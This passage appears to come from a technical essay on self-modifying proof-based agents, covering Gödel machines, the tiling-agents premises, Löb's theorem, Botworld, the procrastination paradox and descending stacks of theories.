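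Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, extend the theorem to programs that read, simulate and modify their own source code. They show that such a program, if suitably equipped, makes the same rewrites in the same order as a Gödel machine and behaves identically between rewrites. The optimality argument still holds because it depends only on the proof, not on what found it. They too assume only that the axioms are consistent. Their extension is theoretical, and they note that the self-improving systems built so far use tests in place of the Gödel machine's proofs.

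### The objection from the machine's own fallback

The optimality theorem does not establish how often a Gödel machine can prove a target theorem. Fallenstein and Soares argued in 2014 that the machine's fallback policy, which is to remain a Gödel machine, is an obstacle to such proofs. Their argument for a proposed new program q is as follows.

1. To switch to q, the machine must prove that switching is strictly better than not switching.
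2. If it does not switch, it will go on accepting proofs in T. The value of not switching therefore depends on which proofs in T it will find.
3. By Gödel's second theorem, T does not prove that T is consistent.
4. If T were inconsistent, it would prove every target theorem, true or false. The machine could then adopt any program at all, depending on which proof its searcher happened to find.
5. By luck, that program might be the best one possible.
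6. The machine cannot rule this out in T, so it cannot prove that switching to q is strictly better than not switching.

The argument holds even if T is consistent, because a proof of the target theorem must exclude every possibility that T leaves open, however far-fetched, including the lucky accident. A separate difficulty arises if q is itself a Gödel machine that uses T, because the original machine must then also show that q's proofs are reliable.

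Fallenstein and Soares conclude that their own method of justifying rewrites does not work for Gödel machines, but one of Schmidhuber's examples shows that a Gödel machine can still justify some rewrites. The machine's initial problem solver begins with a long set-up phase that earns nothing, while the environment gives the highest possible reward for each press of a lever. Suppose that this reward is 1 and 1,000 steps remain. Switching now to a program that presses the lever earns 1,000. If the machine spends even one more step on the set-up phase, it can earn at most 999. T can prove that switching now is better without proving its own consistency.

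The objection applies when the new program is not the best possible. Suppose q earns only 0.9 per step, or 900 in total. The machine would in fact earn nothing if it continued, so q would be a huge improvement. But if a contradiction in T led the machine to the lever-pressing program one step later, it would earn 999. To justify switching to q, the machine has to show that this will not happen.

Such a proof exists in principle for a machine with a limited life. As Weaver notes in another context, a theory can confirm by calculation that any particular proof does not end in "0 = 1". Gödel's theorem only rules out proving this for all proofs at once. T could therefore follow the machine's computation through the remaining 1,000 steps, for every possible series of inputs, and prove that the machine never encounters a contradiction. But without a shortcut, the machine would take at least as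 long to work through those steps as to run them, so the proof would come too late. A machine with an unlimited life cannot use this method at all, because the calculation never ends.

### Whether "at least as good" is enough

Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed target theorem that replaces ">" with "≥", so the machine changes itself as soon as it can prove that the change will not make things worse. Since the 2014 objection is about proving that a rewrite is strictly better, the relaxed theorem seems to avoid it easily.

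The relaxed theorem helps only with ties. If the next step of the set-up phase did not reduce the reward, a lucky machine could still earn 1,000 by switching to the lever one step later. The machine could not prove that switching now is strictly better, but it could prove that it is at least as good. The relaxed theorem also permits rewrites that provably leave the machine's behavior unchanged. It does not help with the program that earns 900. To prove that 900 is at least as much as the machine would earn by continuing, T still has to rule out the accident that leads to 999.

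Even a faster proof searcher is hard to justify. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the searcher is worth the small effort of making the change. This seems obvious if one trusts what the searcher finds, but if T were inconsistent, a faster searcher might reach a disastrous rewrite sooner. To show that speed is an advantage, the machine has to show that the rewrites it will find are likely to be good, which again depends on whether T can be trusted.

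Changing the fallback is more effective than changing the inequality sign. If the default is to stay idle for good, its value does not depend on any future proof, so the possibility that T is inconsistent no longer affects that side of the comparison. However, the optimality theorem is lost. An agent with this default will accept the plan that saves a thousand people, because it compares the plan with permanent inaction and not with further search. The Gödel machine avoids settling for such plans by including its future rewrites in the value of waiting, but it cannot evaluate those rewrites without trusting T.

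### Replies to the objection

Schmidhuber does not appear to have published a reply to the 2014 argument. The closest thing to a reply is in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009), the version that Fallenstein and Soares cite. The paper accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, and adds that without a proof "humans cannot do much either".

This reply fits improvements whose value nobody can establish, but the program that earns 900 is not one of them. A person who believes that T is sound can conclude that the machine will not find a contradiction, and hence that switching is better. This can be proved in a stronger theory that includes the soundness of T as an axiom, but the machine, reasoning in T, cannot prove it. If the builders gave the machine the stronger theory, its fallback would be to keep using that theory, and the same objection would apply.

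Schmidhuber also suggests that a machine that reasons about probabilities avoids some consistency problems, because its observations can go against an uncertain prediction without contradicting the axioms. This does not help T prove that T itself is free of contradictions, which is the problem the objection raises.

The objection does not refute the optimality theorem, which covers only the rewrites that a Gödel machine makes. The theorem's proof assumes from outside the machine that T is consistent, and the machine cannot use that assumption in its own proofs. A Gödel machine could therefore satisfy the theorem and still miss most of the improvements that its builders would recognize as safe.

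## Approving a successor of the same design

The verifier treats a rewrite like any other action and accepts it only with a proof that EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)). For an action that moves a robot's arm, the proof can be about the arm and the objects around it. But most of the expected utility of installing a new program comes from what that program does afterwards, so the proof has to cover the future behaviour of another agent.

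The parent is the agent that makes the decision, and the successor is the agent that exists afterwards. The successor may be the parent with a new program, or a separate machine that the parent builds. If the successor is also a suggester-verifier agent, it may later approve a successor of its own, and the design can repeat across generations like tiles across a floor. An agent's approval of a successor with the same design is therefore called tiling.

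The problem arises even when an agent keeps its program unchanged. In Fallenstein and Soares's model, an agent that moves its arm and keeps its program installs a successor identical to itself. Unless the move is its fallback action, the agent needs a proof that covers what this successor will do.

### Reasoning about a successor without predicting it

The most direct way to evaluate a successor would be to work out what it will do on each possible observation, which would require the parent to run the successor's suggester on every one. A successor with only 30 on-off sensors has more than a billion possible observations. After running the suggester on all of them, the parent would already have found all the successor's good suggestions and would have little reason to build it.

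According to the Vingean principle, an agent must reason abstractly about successors smarter than itself. As MIRI explains, an agent that could predict its successors' actions in detail would already be as smart as they are.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could have played at least as well by making those moves. Its programmers could not predict them, but they knew how the program searched through possible continuations of a game, so they had good reason to believe it would choose moves that helped it win.

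The principle applies to agents with limited time, which includes every agent that would benefit from a faster or cleverer successor. A person with enough paper could in theory predict Deep Blue's moves by carrying out every step of its program, but this would take as much computation as the program itself and, by hand, far longer than any game.

Testing the successor does not solve the problem. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers a verifier that can only run an agent and observe what it does. The agent's behaviour depends on its context, a string of symbols of limited length, and the paper constructs an agent that goes through every context of the full length before repeating one. If the verifier stops early, it misses at least one context that the agent will reach, and an agent that is unsafe only in that context would have passed the same tests.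 With 50 binary symbols, there are about 10¹⁵ contexts.

This argument does not apply to a verifier that can read the successor's program and reason about its design. No method can decide for every possible program whether it is safe, but the parent doesn't need one, because it can reject any successor it hasn't proved safe. Soares points out that many policies are unsafe and that only some of the safe ones are provably safe.

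Standard decision theory is poorly suited to this kind of reasoning. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, Bayesian decision theory assumes that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, including the output of any program it can describe. The theory therefore cannot model an agent that knows its future self will act rationally but does not know exactly which policy that future self will follow.

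Formal proofs can respect the Vingean principle because they can establish something about all of a successor's actions without listing any of them. In such proofs, the successor's observations and actions appear only in general statements, such as "for every observation o′ and every action a′, if the successor takes a′ after observing o′, then …".

A parent can establish that a suggester-verifier successor will always take either its fallback action or an action for which it has a valid proof. To do so, the parent needs only the verifier's few lines of code and no knowledge of the suggester.

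Weaver explains that approving a successor is harder than accepting another agent's judgement about one action, because the first agent has to affirm in advance that any judgement its successor might make will be correct. It can't wait to check the successor's proof, because by then the successor is in control.

### Four premises about the successor

In *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, Soares places a parent agent and its successor in a causal graph. The parent occupies a node A, which receives an observation and produces an action. One arrow from A leads to another node, A′, which has its own observation. The parent can build a successor if its action can determine the successor's policy, π′, which specifies how A′ responds to each observation.

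The successor's fallback policy, theory, observation and action are f′, T′, o′ and a′. Two more quantities describe the situation after the parent has observed o and taken action a:

- p(o′) is the probability that the successor observes o′.
- EU′(o′, a′) is the expected utility if the successor then observes o′ and takes action a′.

Soares shows that the parent can prove the target theorem if it can prove four premises. Soares numbers them, but names are easier to follow.

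- Design: for every o′ and a′, if π′(o′) = a′, then either a′ = f′(o′) or □_T′(EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′))).
- Fallback: Σ p(o′) · EU′(o′, f′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, f(o)), where the sum runs over all the successor's possible observations.
- Soundness: for every number n, □_T′ φ(n) → φ(n). The parent needs this for every formula φ with one free variable.
- Installation: if the parent observes o and takes action a, then with probability 1 the node A′ behaves as π′ prescribes.

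The parent's verifier accepts only proofs in T, so each of these premises must be provable in T, not just true.

The design premise is that the successor acts only on its fallback policy or on a proof. If the successor runs the suggester-verifier program from earlier, the parent can prove this premise by checking each of the program's possible outcomes. The successor doesn't have to run the parent's exact code, as long as the parent can prove the premise about the successor.

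This premise also ensures that the successor pursues the parent's goals. The inequality inside the box uses the parent's utility function, so a successor that judged its actions by a different one would not satisfy the premise. *Embedded Agency* notes that an agent that builds another agent, instead of relying on its own future self, has to give it the right values. Here the parent can copy its definition of utility into the successor, but any errors in that definition are copied too.

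The fallback premise requires that, on average, having the parent take action a and the successor then take its own default action is at least as good as having the parent take its default action now. It may be worse for some of the observations that the successor could make.

The soundness premise, a version of the reflection schema, is that if T′ proves that a particular number has a property, then the number has it. The installation premise rules out cases where the parent approves one program but a different one runs.

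### Deriving the target theorem

The derivation has seven steps, all of which take place inside T.

1. T ⊢ EU(o, a) = Σ p(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′)). By the installation premise, the successor really does follow π′, so the value of the parent's action is the average value of what π′ does.
2. T ⊢ for every o′, either π′(o′) = f′(o′), or T′ proves that the action π′(o′) is at least as good as f′(o′). This is the design premise.
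3. T ⊢ for every o′ and a′, □_T′(EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′))) → EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)). This follows from the soundness premise. There are finitely many pairs of an observation and an action, so one can number them and let φ(n) be the inequality for pair number n.
4. T ⊢ for every o′, EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)). If the successor takes its fallback action, the two sides are equal. Otherwise T′ proves the inequality, and by step 3 it is true.
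5. T ⊢ Σ p(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ Σ p(o′) · EU′(o′, f′(o′)). Multiply each inequality in step 4 by the probability p(o′), which is never negative, and add the results.
6. T ⊢ Σ p(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, f(o)), by step 5 and the fallback premise.
7. T ⊢ EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)), by steps 1 and 6.

Step 7 is the target theorem. If the parent's suggester has proofs of the four premises, it can combine them in this way and submit the result, and the verifier will allow the rewrite.

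Steps 2 to 4 repeat the builders' argument that a suggester-verifier agent does at least as well as its fallback policy. The builders argued from outside T, relying on their belief that T is sound. The parent has to make the same argument about its successor from inside T, so it has to prove in T that T′ is sound.

The parent does not have to look more than one generation ahead. The successor's action a′ may itself be a rewrite, but EU′(o′, a′) already includes the consequences of every later generation. The successor must prove that its own rewrite is acceptable, which requires the same four premises, this time about its own successor and with proofs in T′.

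The guarantee also doesn't weaken over generations. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a post that announced the 2013 paper, gives this as a reason to use something like proof for changes that could be catastrophic. If each rewrite had an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of getting through 100 rewrites would be about 37%. A proof adds no such risk at each step if its axioms are true.

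A discussion beneath the same post explains why probability estimates cannot simply replace the proofs. New evidence can overturn an estimate but cannot invalidate a proof. If the successor accepts an action because the evidence from its suggester makes the action look good, the parent cannot infer that the action is good, because the suggester may have left out contrary evidence. If the successor accepts only proofs in a sound theory, nothing the suggester leaves out can make the conclusion false.

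### When installation can fail

Few real agents could prove the installation premise. Soares mentions that it could fail because of cosmic rays, unexpected faults or other agents that try to control the same machine. Fallenstein and Soares describe such failures more generally as a breakdown of the boundary between the agent and its environment, after which the agent no longer simply makes an observation and carries out the action its policy selects.

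To allow for failure, let p(∗) be the probability that installation fails, and let v be the expected utility if it does. Let p(o′) now be the probability that installation succeeds and the successor observes o′, so that p(∗) and all the p(o′) add up to 1. The value of the parent's action is then

EU(o, a) = p(∗) · v + Σ p(o′) · EU′(o′, π′(o′))

The parent no longer has to prove that installation is certain. Instead, it proves a stronger version of the fallback premise, which takes the risk of failure into account:

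p(∗) · v + Σ p(o′) · EU′(o′, f′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, f(o))

The rest of the derivation hardly changes. Steps 2 to 4 still show that the successor's action is at least as good as its fallback action on every observation. Adding p(∗) · v to both sides of step 5 and applying the new premise gives the target theorem.

Suppose the parent has a fallback action worth 0.6 and is considering a successor with two possible observations. Installation fails with probability 0.05, in which case the outcome is worth 0.2.

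| What happens | Probability | Value if the successor takes its fallback action | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation fails | 0.05 | 0.2 (no successor) | 0.010 |
| The successor makes the first observation | 0.55 | 0.7 | 0.385 |
| The successor makes the second observation | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.240 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.635 |

The total, 0.635, is more than 0.6, so the new fallback premise holds. If the parent can also prove the design and soundness premises, it can approve the successor.

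The total is a lower bound on the rewrite's value, which may be much higher. If the successor finds an action worth 0.9 after the first observation and nothing better than its fallback after the second, the rewrite is worth 0.01 + 0.495 + 0.24 = 0.745. If it finds a perfect action in both cases, the rewrite is worth 0.96. The parent only needs to prove that the successor will do no worse than its fallback policy. It doesn't need to know which of these outcomes will occur or what the actions would be.

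The parent doesn't need exact probabilities either. The target theorem is an inequality, so bounds may be enough. If the other figures stay in proportion, the premise would hold for any probability of failure up to about 12.6%.

In this argument, the parent credits the successor only for its fallback policy, not for the better actions that its suggester may find. Suppose the successor's fallback action were worth 0.6 after either observation, the same as the parent's. The total would be 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.58, and the parent could not approve the rewrite by this argument, even if the new suggester would almost certainly find actions worth 0.9. A better fallback policy has to make up for any risk or loss from the rewrite, unless the parent can prove something about what the new suggester will find.

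For the same reason, the argument holds whether the new suggester is excellent or useless. With the figures in the table, the parent could approve a successor whose suggester always returned an error.

### Botworld, a world where an agent can prove the premises

The design, fallback and installation premises all depend on facts about programs and their surroundings. To study agents that have to establish such facts, Soares and Fallenstein created Botworld, a simulated world that MIRI released in 2014. The agents' computations are part of that world, whereas in the usual models of artificial agents, the agent and its environment interact only through fixed input and output channels. MIRI notes that an agent built on such a model could not understand how heat might cause errors in its own memory.

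Botworld is a grid of squares that can contain robots and items. Each robot has a small computer, which runs for a fixed number of ticks at every time step and then outputs a command for the robot. Robots can move, pick up items, inspect one another's programs, destroy one another, and build new robots from parts. A player's score depends on the items that robots are carrying on the player's home square at the end of the game.

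Soares shows how to turn a Botworld game into a causal graph. Every square has a node for each time step, and so does every robot that might be in it. *Exploring Botworld* describes an update that divides each step into two phases. First the robots' commands take effect in the environment, and then their computers run. The graph has a node for the state of each square between these phases, which determines what the robots there observe. It also has a node for every tick of every robot's computer.

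Suppose a robot is standing on a square with parts for a second robot and considers building one that runs a suggester-verifier program. It could prove the premises about its surroundings and its successor's program as follows.

- For the installation premise, it uses the rules for building robots, which determine what program the new robot will contain. If another robot might interfere, it uses the version that allows for failure.
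- For the design premise, it examines the program that it is about to install. Because the computer runs for a fixed number of ticks, it also has to show that the program will finish in time, or that the fallback command will be in place if it does not.
- For the fallback premise, it works out the result of a simple default plan, such as picking up a particular item and carrying it home, and compares this with the result of its own default action.

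Soares concludes that a robot with enough knowledge of the rules can prove the installation premise for its own computer at the next time step, and for the computer of any new robot it can build. He adds that the graph's structure is suited to proving the fallback premise.

Writing out such proofs in full is much harder than showing that they exist. Kumar and Fallenstein set out to build a Botworld agent that could turn itself into a provably safe agent of the same general design, where "safe" could mean, for example, that a certain robot is never destroyed. By January 2017 they had expressed Botworld's rules in a formal logic, designed the agent, and completed part of the proof that the design was correct. One difficulty was that the suggester's proof had to include its own copy of Botworld's definitions, and their software slowed down disproportionately as the number of definitions grew.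 They estimated that a complete self-improving agent would take four person-years of work, on top of the more than 25 that had already gone into the underlying tools.

These difficulties come from scale, and they arise even in a world whose rules are completely known. An agent in the physical world would also need true axioms about its surroundings, and no one can copy those from a rulebook.

### The premise about the successor's theory

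The soundness premise is different because it concerns only whether the theorems of T′ are true, not the environment. Knowing every rule of its world and being able to install its successor with certainty would not help a parent prove that T′ is sound. Fallenstein and Soares likewise separate their assumptions about the environment from their assumption about the two theories.

Examining the successor's code cannot establish that what T′ proves is true either. It can confirm that the successor's checker accepts only valid proofs in T′, but the design already assumes this.

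The parent needs this premise. Suppose T′ is PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". As in the earlier example with this theory, a valid proof can lead the successor to take a worthless action. If this happens after the first observation, the successor gives up 0.7 for an action worth 0. With the probabilities in the table, the rewrite is worth 0.01 + 0 + 0.24 = 0.25, below the 0.6 the parent would have got from its fallback action. This happens even though the design premise and the fallback premise, with its allowance for failure, both still hold.

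Weaver describes one way to avoid the premise, which is to let the second agent prove theorems but not act. The first agent can then check each proof as it arrives, so it never has to trust proofs it has not seen. In suggester-verifier terms, the second agent becomes a new suggester for the old verifier. This restricts which parts of its own code the machine may rewrite, so the original verifier must stay in place permanently.

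Under the Vingean principle, the parent cannot predict the actual choice of a much more capable successor, so it cannot prove directly that this choice is good. *Vingean Reflection*, an overview of open problems, identifies the difficulty: without a general reason to trust its future self's proofs, an agent seems to need to know in advance which action its future self will take.

T can prove the soundness premise for some choices of T′. But a successor with exactly the parent's design uses the parent's theory, so T′ = T. To prove the premise, T would then have to prove the reflection schema for its own proofs, and by Löb's theorem no consistent theory of this kind can do so.

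## Why the verifier cannot vouch for its own theory

When the successor uses the parent's theory, the soundness premise becomes

T ⊢ for every n, □φ(n) → φ(n)

for every formula φ with one free variable. The box now refers to proofs in T itself. Builders who believe that T is sound may be tempted to add this schema to T as an axiom, with the box also covering proofs that use the new axiom.

### Applying Löb's theorem to the successor's fallback policy

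The derivation of the target theorem used the schema for only one formula. Let φ(n) be the inequality EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)) for the successor's nth possible observation-action pair, and let ψ be the statement that φ(n) holds for every pair.

1. T ⊢ for every n, □φ(n) → φ(n). This is the soundness premise with T′ = T.
2. T ⊢ □ψ → for every n, □φ(n). A proof of the general statement becomes a proof of any instance with one more line.
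3. T ⊢ □ψ → ψ, from lines 1 and 2.
4. T ⊢ ψ, by Löb's theorem.

T now proves that every action available to the successor, after any observation, is at least as good as its fallback action. As Fallenstein and Soares remark, this would make the new fallback policy the worst possible policy. The successor's verifier would then accept even a worthless action.

The parent's verifier fails in the same way. The schema covers every formula, including the parent's own target theorem, so T proves EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)) for every action a the parent could take now. The suggester needs no skill to find these proofs, because Löb's proof gives a fixed method for constructing them. The suggester can therefore get any action it prefers accepted, even though the verifier checks every proof correctly.

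Restricting the axiom to the one formula used in the four lines above does not help, because the derivation still works. The restricted axiom makes T prove something false if any action is worse than the fallback, and the full schema makes T inconsistent.

Giving the successor a stronger theory doesn't help either. If T can prove that T′ proves everything T does, then a proof in T that T′ is sound also proves that T is sound, and Löb's theorem applies again. *Embedded Agency* describes this as an obstacle to trusting reasoning systems more powerful than one's own.

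### What ZFC can and cannot approve

Suppose the builders leave out the axiom and use plain ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, then by Löb's theorem it proves the premise for φ only if it proves ψ, which says that the successor's fallback policy is the worst possible. If ZFC does prove ψ, the parent doesn't need the premise, because any policy would do at least as well as the fallback. Otherwise, the derivation fails at its third step, where the parent has to infer that what the successor proves is true.

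The Löbian obstacle is that a consistent proof-based agent cannot prove that a successor using the same theory proves only truths. Even an agent that keeps its program and only moves its arm cannot justify the move by arguing that its future self will prove only truths, unless the move is its default action.

Löb's theorem blocks the general argument, but some proofs about particular successors are still possible. Suppose a successor controls only a lamp, and T proves that each of its possible actions is worth at least 0.6, the value of the parent's own default. The parent can then approve the successor without knowing anything about the successor's theory.

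The parent's suggester could also run the new suggester, which is a deterministic program, on each of the finitely many observations. If the new suggester returns a valid proof, the parent can copy it, because the proof is already in T. Otherwise the successor takes its fallback action, and no proof is needed for that observation. Together with the fallback and installation premises, the copied proofs yield the target theorem without T having to prove its own soundness.

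*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that the obstacle forbids "full certification of a structural successor." But the Vingean principle rules out the calculation in practice.

In Weaver's general description of this problem, a machine may have a short proof that some statement φ is provable, and perhaps even a program that would write out the proof of φ, but that proof is astronomically long. Although the machine has established how the calculation would end, it is not allowed to act until it has carried the calculation out. The same restriction applies when a helper that uses the same theory reports that it has proved φ. The report establishes only □φ, that φ is provable, so the machine has to fetch the proof and check it line by line.

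With infinitely many cases, the problem is no longer only the amount of computation. Suppose the successor can receive messages of any length. The parent might prove that for every message n, T proves φ(n), and still be unable to prove that φ(n) holds for every n. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether some theory could at least always make this step, and Weaver shows that no consistent theory of the relevant kind can. Let φ(n) be "n is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in T". T can prove that each φ(n) is provable in T. If n is not such a code, a finite check proves φ(n). If n is such a code, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including φ(n). If T could then conclude that φ(n) holds for every n, it would prove its own consistency.

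### Relaxing the rule or limiting the proofs

Because the parent can prove □φ but not φ, Weaver considers letting the verifier accept a proof of either. This works for the helper and for the astronomically long proof, but the parent still can't approve a successor that follows the same relaxed rule. Such a successor may act on a proof of □φ, so the parent can show only □□φ, which has one more box than its own rule accepts. Accepting any number of boxes still leaves a gap, because the parent doesn't know how many the successor's proof will have. In Weaver's simplest case, a machine proves "φ or □φ". Either half seems to justify the action, but the machine can't generally prove either one separately.

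The successor could instead accept only proofs up to some length. For any particular limit of k symbols, T does prove "if φ has a proof of at most k symbols, then φ". The proof consists of checking every string of at most k symbols. If one of them is a proof of φ, then T proves φ; otherwise, T proves that there is no such proof. But checking every string is another enormous calculation, and a shorter argument would have to cover all large limits at once.

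Such an argument runs into a bounded form of Löb's theorem, due to Andrew Critch, which *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) restates. Let φ[k] be a statement that may mention the limit k. Suppose T proves that, for every k above some number, φ[k] is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols. Then for every sufficiently large k, φ[k] has such a proof, even if it is false. This result can be welcome in game theory, where it shows that two copies of a program that cooperates only after proving that the other will cooperate do cooperate, if their limits are large enough. In that case finding the proof makes the statement true, but proving that an action is valuable does not make it valuable.

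*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds the same difficulty outside arithmetic and set theory, in the standard logics of knowledge and belief. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on these logics. They assume that an agent knows every theorem of the logic, can combine what it knows, and knows that it knows it. These assumptions correspond to D1, D2 and D3. Logics of knowledge also assume that whatever an agent knows is true, which is the reflection schema with "knows" in place of "proves". They become inconsistent if the language also contains self-referential sentences of the kind Löb's proof uses. The usual logic of belief allows false beliefs but assumes that no agent believes a contradiction. This assumption is the schema's instance for "0 = 1", and it is enough to produce the same inconsistency.

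### The procrastination paradox

Fallenstein and Soares offer an example that involves almost no logic. An agent's goal is for someone to press a certain button, at any time. There are infinitely many steps, and at each one the agent makes the same observation and can either press the button or wait. If it waits, its program stays the same and it faces exactly the same situation at the next step.

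The agent considers waiting and reasons as follows.

1. If it waits now, the same agent will face the same choice at the next step.
2. It will then either press the button or wait again.
3. If it waits again, it will have found a valid argument that the button will still get pressed later.
4. Its future reasoning is reliable, so in that case the button really will get pressed later.
5. Either way, the button gets pressed, so there is no harm in waiting now.

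The agent therefore waits. At the next step nothing has changed, so it reasons the same way and waits again. It does this at every step and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

The agent goes wrong at step 4, although that step looks the most harmless. It waits because a later version of it will have a reason to wait, and that version's reason depends on a still later version's. No version's reason depends on an actual press.

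### The formal version

To put the example into the suggester-verifier model, let pressing be the fallback action and set

EU(press) = 1

EU(wait) = EU(the action that the same agent takes when run again)

If the agent presses when run again, the second equation gives EU(wait) = 1. If it waits, the equation gives only EU(wait) = EU(wait), which holds for any number. But an agent that always waits never presses the button, so waiting is actually worth 0.

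The target theorem for waiting is w ≥ EU(press), or w ≥ 1. A theory T that proves its own soundness can prove this theorem in a few lines.

1. T ⊢ when the agent runs again, it either presses or has a valid proof in T that w ≥ 1. This follows from the verifier's program.
2. T ⊢ if it presses, then w = 1.
3. T ⊢ if it has a valid proof that w ≥ 1, then w ≥ 1. This is the soundness premise.
4. T ⊢ w ≥ 1, since it holds in both cases.

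If the suggester submits this proof, the verifier accepts it and the agent waits. A deterministic suggester that receives the same observation will return the same proof at every later step, so the agent keeps waiting and gets 0 when it could have had 1. The guarantee that the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy fails here because it depends on T being sound.

Without line 3, the proof would stop at "w ≥ 1, or T proves w ≥ 1". This has the form of Weaver's "φ or □φ", which seems like it should justify action. Accepting it as sufficient here would justify waiting for ever. A consistent theory also could not adopt the step from "φ or □φ" to φ as a general rule. T always proves "T is consistent, or T proves that T is consistent", because an inconsistent theory proves everything, so the rule would let T prove its own consistency.

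The proof that the agent should wait is a special case of the general argument for approving a successor. Waiting changes nothing, so it certainly installs the successor. The successor acts only on its fallback policy or on a proof. Its fallback action is to press, which is worth 1, the same as the parent's. The design, fallback and installation premises are therefore true, and only the soundness premise is false. The builders may have started with a sound theory, but adding the axiom that it is sound made it unsound.

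### Deadlines and discounts

The example depends on a goal for which no delay is too long. If the button stopped working after 100 steps, waiting at step 100 would be worth 0, so the agent would have a reason to press it then, regardless of what any later version of itself would do. Earlier delays would do no harm, and the informal argument for them would be correct.

Alternatively, suppose that each step of delay reduces the value of a press by 10%. Pressing now is still worth 1, but now

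EU(wait) = 0.9 × EU(the action that the same agent takes when run again)

Waiting is worth 0.9 if the agent presses at the next step, and it can never be worth more because no utility is above 1. The informal argument that waiting does no harm therefore no longer holds, and an agent that reasons correctly presses at once. A very late press also no longer counts as a success, since after 50 steps of delay it is worth only about 0.005.

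But the discount does not fix a theory T that proves its own soundness. T still proves "if T proves w ≥ 1, then w ≥ 1", so by Löb's theorem it proves w ≥ 1. It also proves w ≤ 0.9 by simple arithmetic. T is therefore inconsistent and proves every target theorem, so the verifier accepts waiting if the suggester proposes it. The deadline does not fix this either. Changing the goal removes the agent's plausible reason for delay, but T is inconsistent whatever the goal is.

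### How ZFC solves the paradox

When T = ZFC, the soundness premise is unavailable, so line 3 of the formal proof fails and the suggester cannot use this argument to get waiting approved. The agent takes its fallback action and presses the button. This is why Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox".

The solution works however clever the suggester is. If the suggester submitted a valid ZFC proof that w ≥ 1, the agent would wait at this step and at every later one, so w would be 0 and ZFC would have proved a false statement. Therefore, if ZFC is sound and its axioms describe the button correctly, no suggester can produce such a proof about its own agent.

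The statement w ≥ 1 can still be true. If the suggester always returns an error, the agent would press at the next step, so w is 1, and ZFC can prove this by running the suggester. The statement is true only because the suggester doesn't submit a proof of it. A suggester that did submit one would be a different program, and its agent would have a different w.

An agent that reasons in ZFC cannot treat its successor's proofs as true. This is the right result when the successor would use them to put off a task forever, but the wrong one when it would use them to find better actions. The two cases have the same form, so a remedy that simply restores the blocked argument will also restore the paradox.

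### What a remedy has to achieve

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes research on the obstacle as a search for ways to reason about successors "without collapsing into inconsistency or conservatism". A theory that proves its own soundness is inconsistent, and ZFC is too conservative. The button shows that avoiding both faults is not enough.

Suppose the agent at each step uses a different theory from an endless series T₁, T₂, and so on, where each theory proves that the next one is sound. The argument for waiting still works, because it never required the two theories to be the same. Löb's theorem does not apply directly, since no theory has to prove its own soundness. T₁ proves that the second agent will press or will have a proof in T₂ that someone presses later. Since T₁ also proves that T₂ is sound, it proves that waiting is harmless. T₂ proves the same about the third agent,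 and so on. If every suggester submits this argument, nobody presses the button, and every theory in the series has proved a falsehood.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed an infinite series of theories in which each proves the next one sound. Fallenstein notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these theories are consistent but unsound. The builders of a proposed remedy therefore need more than a proof that it is consistent.

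Replacing proofs with probabilities does not automatically avoid the problem. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities, partly to get round the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares report that this system faces almost the same procrastination paradox. They expect similar difficulties in other frameworks, because the agent's informal reasoning in the paradox requires only that it sufficiently trust its successor's conclusions, however the successor reaches them.

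A remedy must let a parent approve a good successor of the same design without predicting that successor's actions, but it must not let the parent approve endless delay. To do both, the remedy has to limit either which theories an agent may trust or which conclusions an agent may accept on trust.

The button example suggests one way to limit which proofs a theory trusts. Even if "The button will be pressed at some time" is false, no observation will ever refute it, since the press might always come later. But if "The world is never destroyed" is false, it fails at some definite time. Fallenstein shows that an endless series of sound theories can each trust the next one's proofs of statements of this second kind, provided that a finite calculation can check what happens up to any given time.

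## Theories and restrictions that let a verifier approve successors

The simplest way to avoid the Löbian obstacle is to give every successor a weaker theory than its parent's, so that no theory has to prove its own soundness.

### A descending stack of theories

Fallenstein and Soares describe a version that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed in 2013. T₀ is ZFC, and each higher theory adds the soundness premise for the theory directly below it:

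Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ together with "for every k, □φ(k) → φ(k)", for every formula φ

The box here refers to proofs in Tₙ. If ZFC is sound, the axioms that T₁ adds are true, so T₁ is also sound, and the same reasoning applies at every higher level. One can also prove that all these theories are consistent by adding to ZFC the axiom that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Such a cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach by collecting all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets.

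An agent that starts with T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ contains the soundness premise for T₆. That successor can approve one that uses T₅, and so on. The seventh rewrite installs an agent that uses T₀, which is ZFC. This agent cannot approve a successor by the same argument, because ZFC contains no soundness premise for any theory in the stack.

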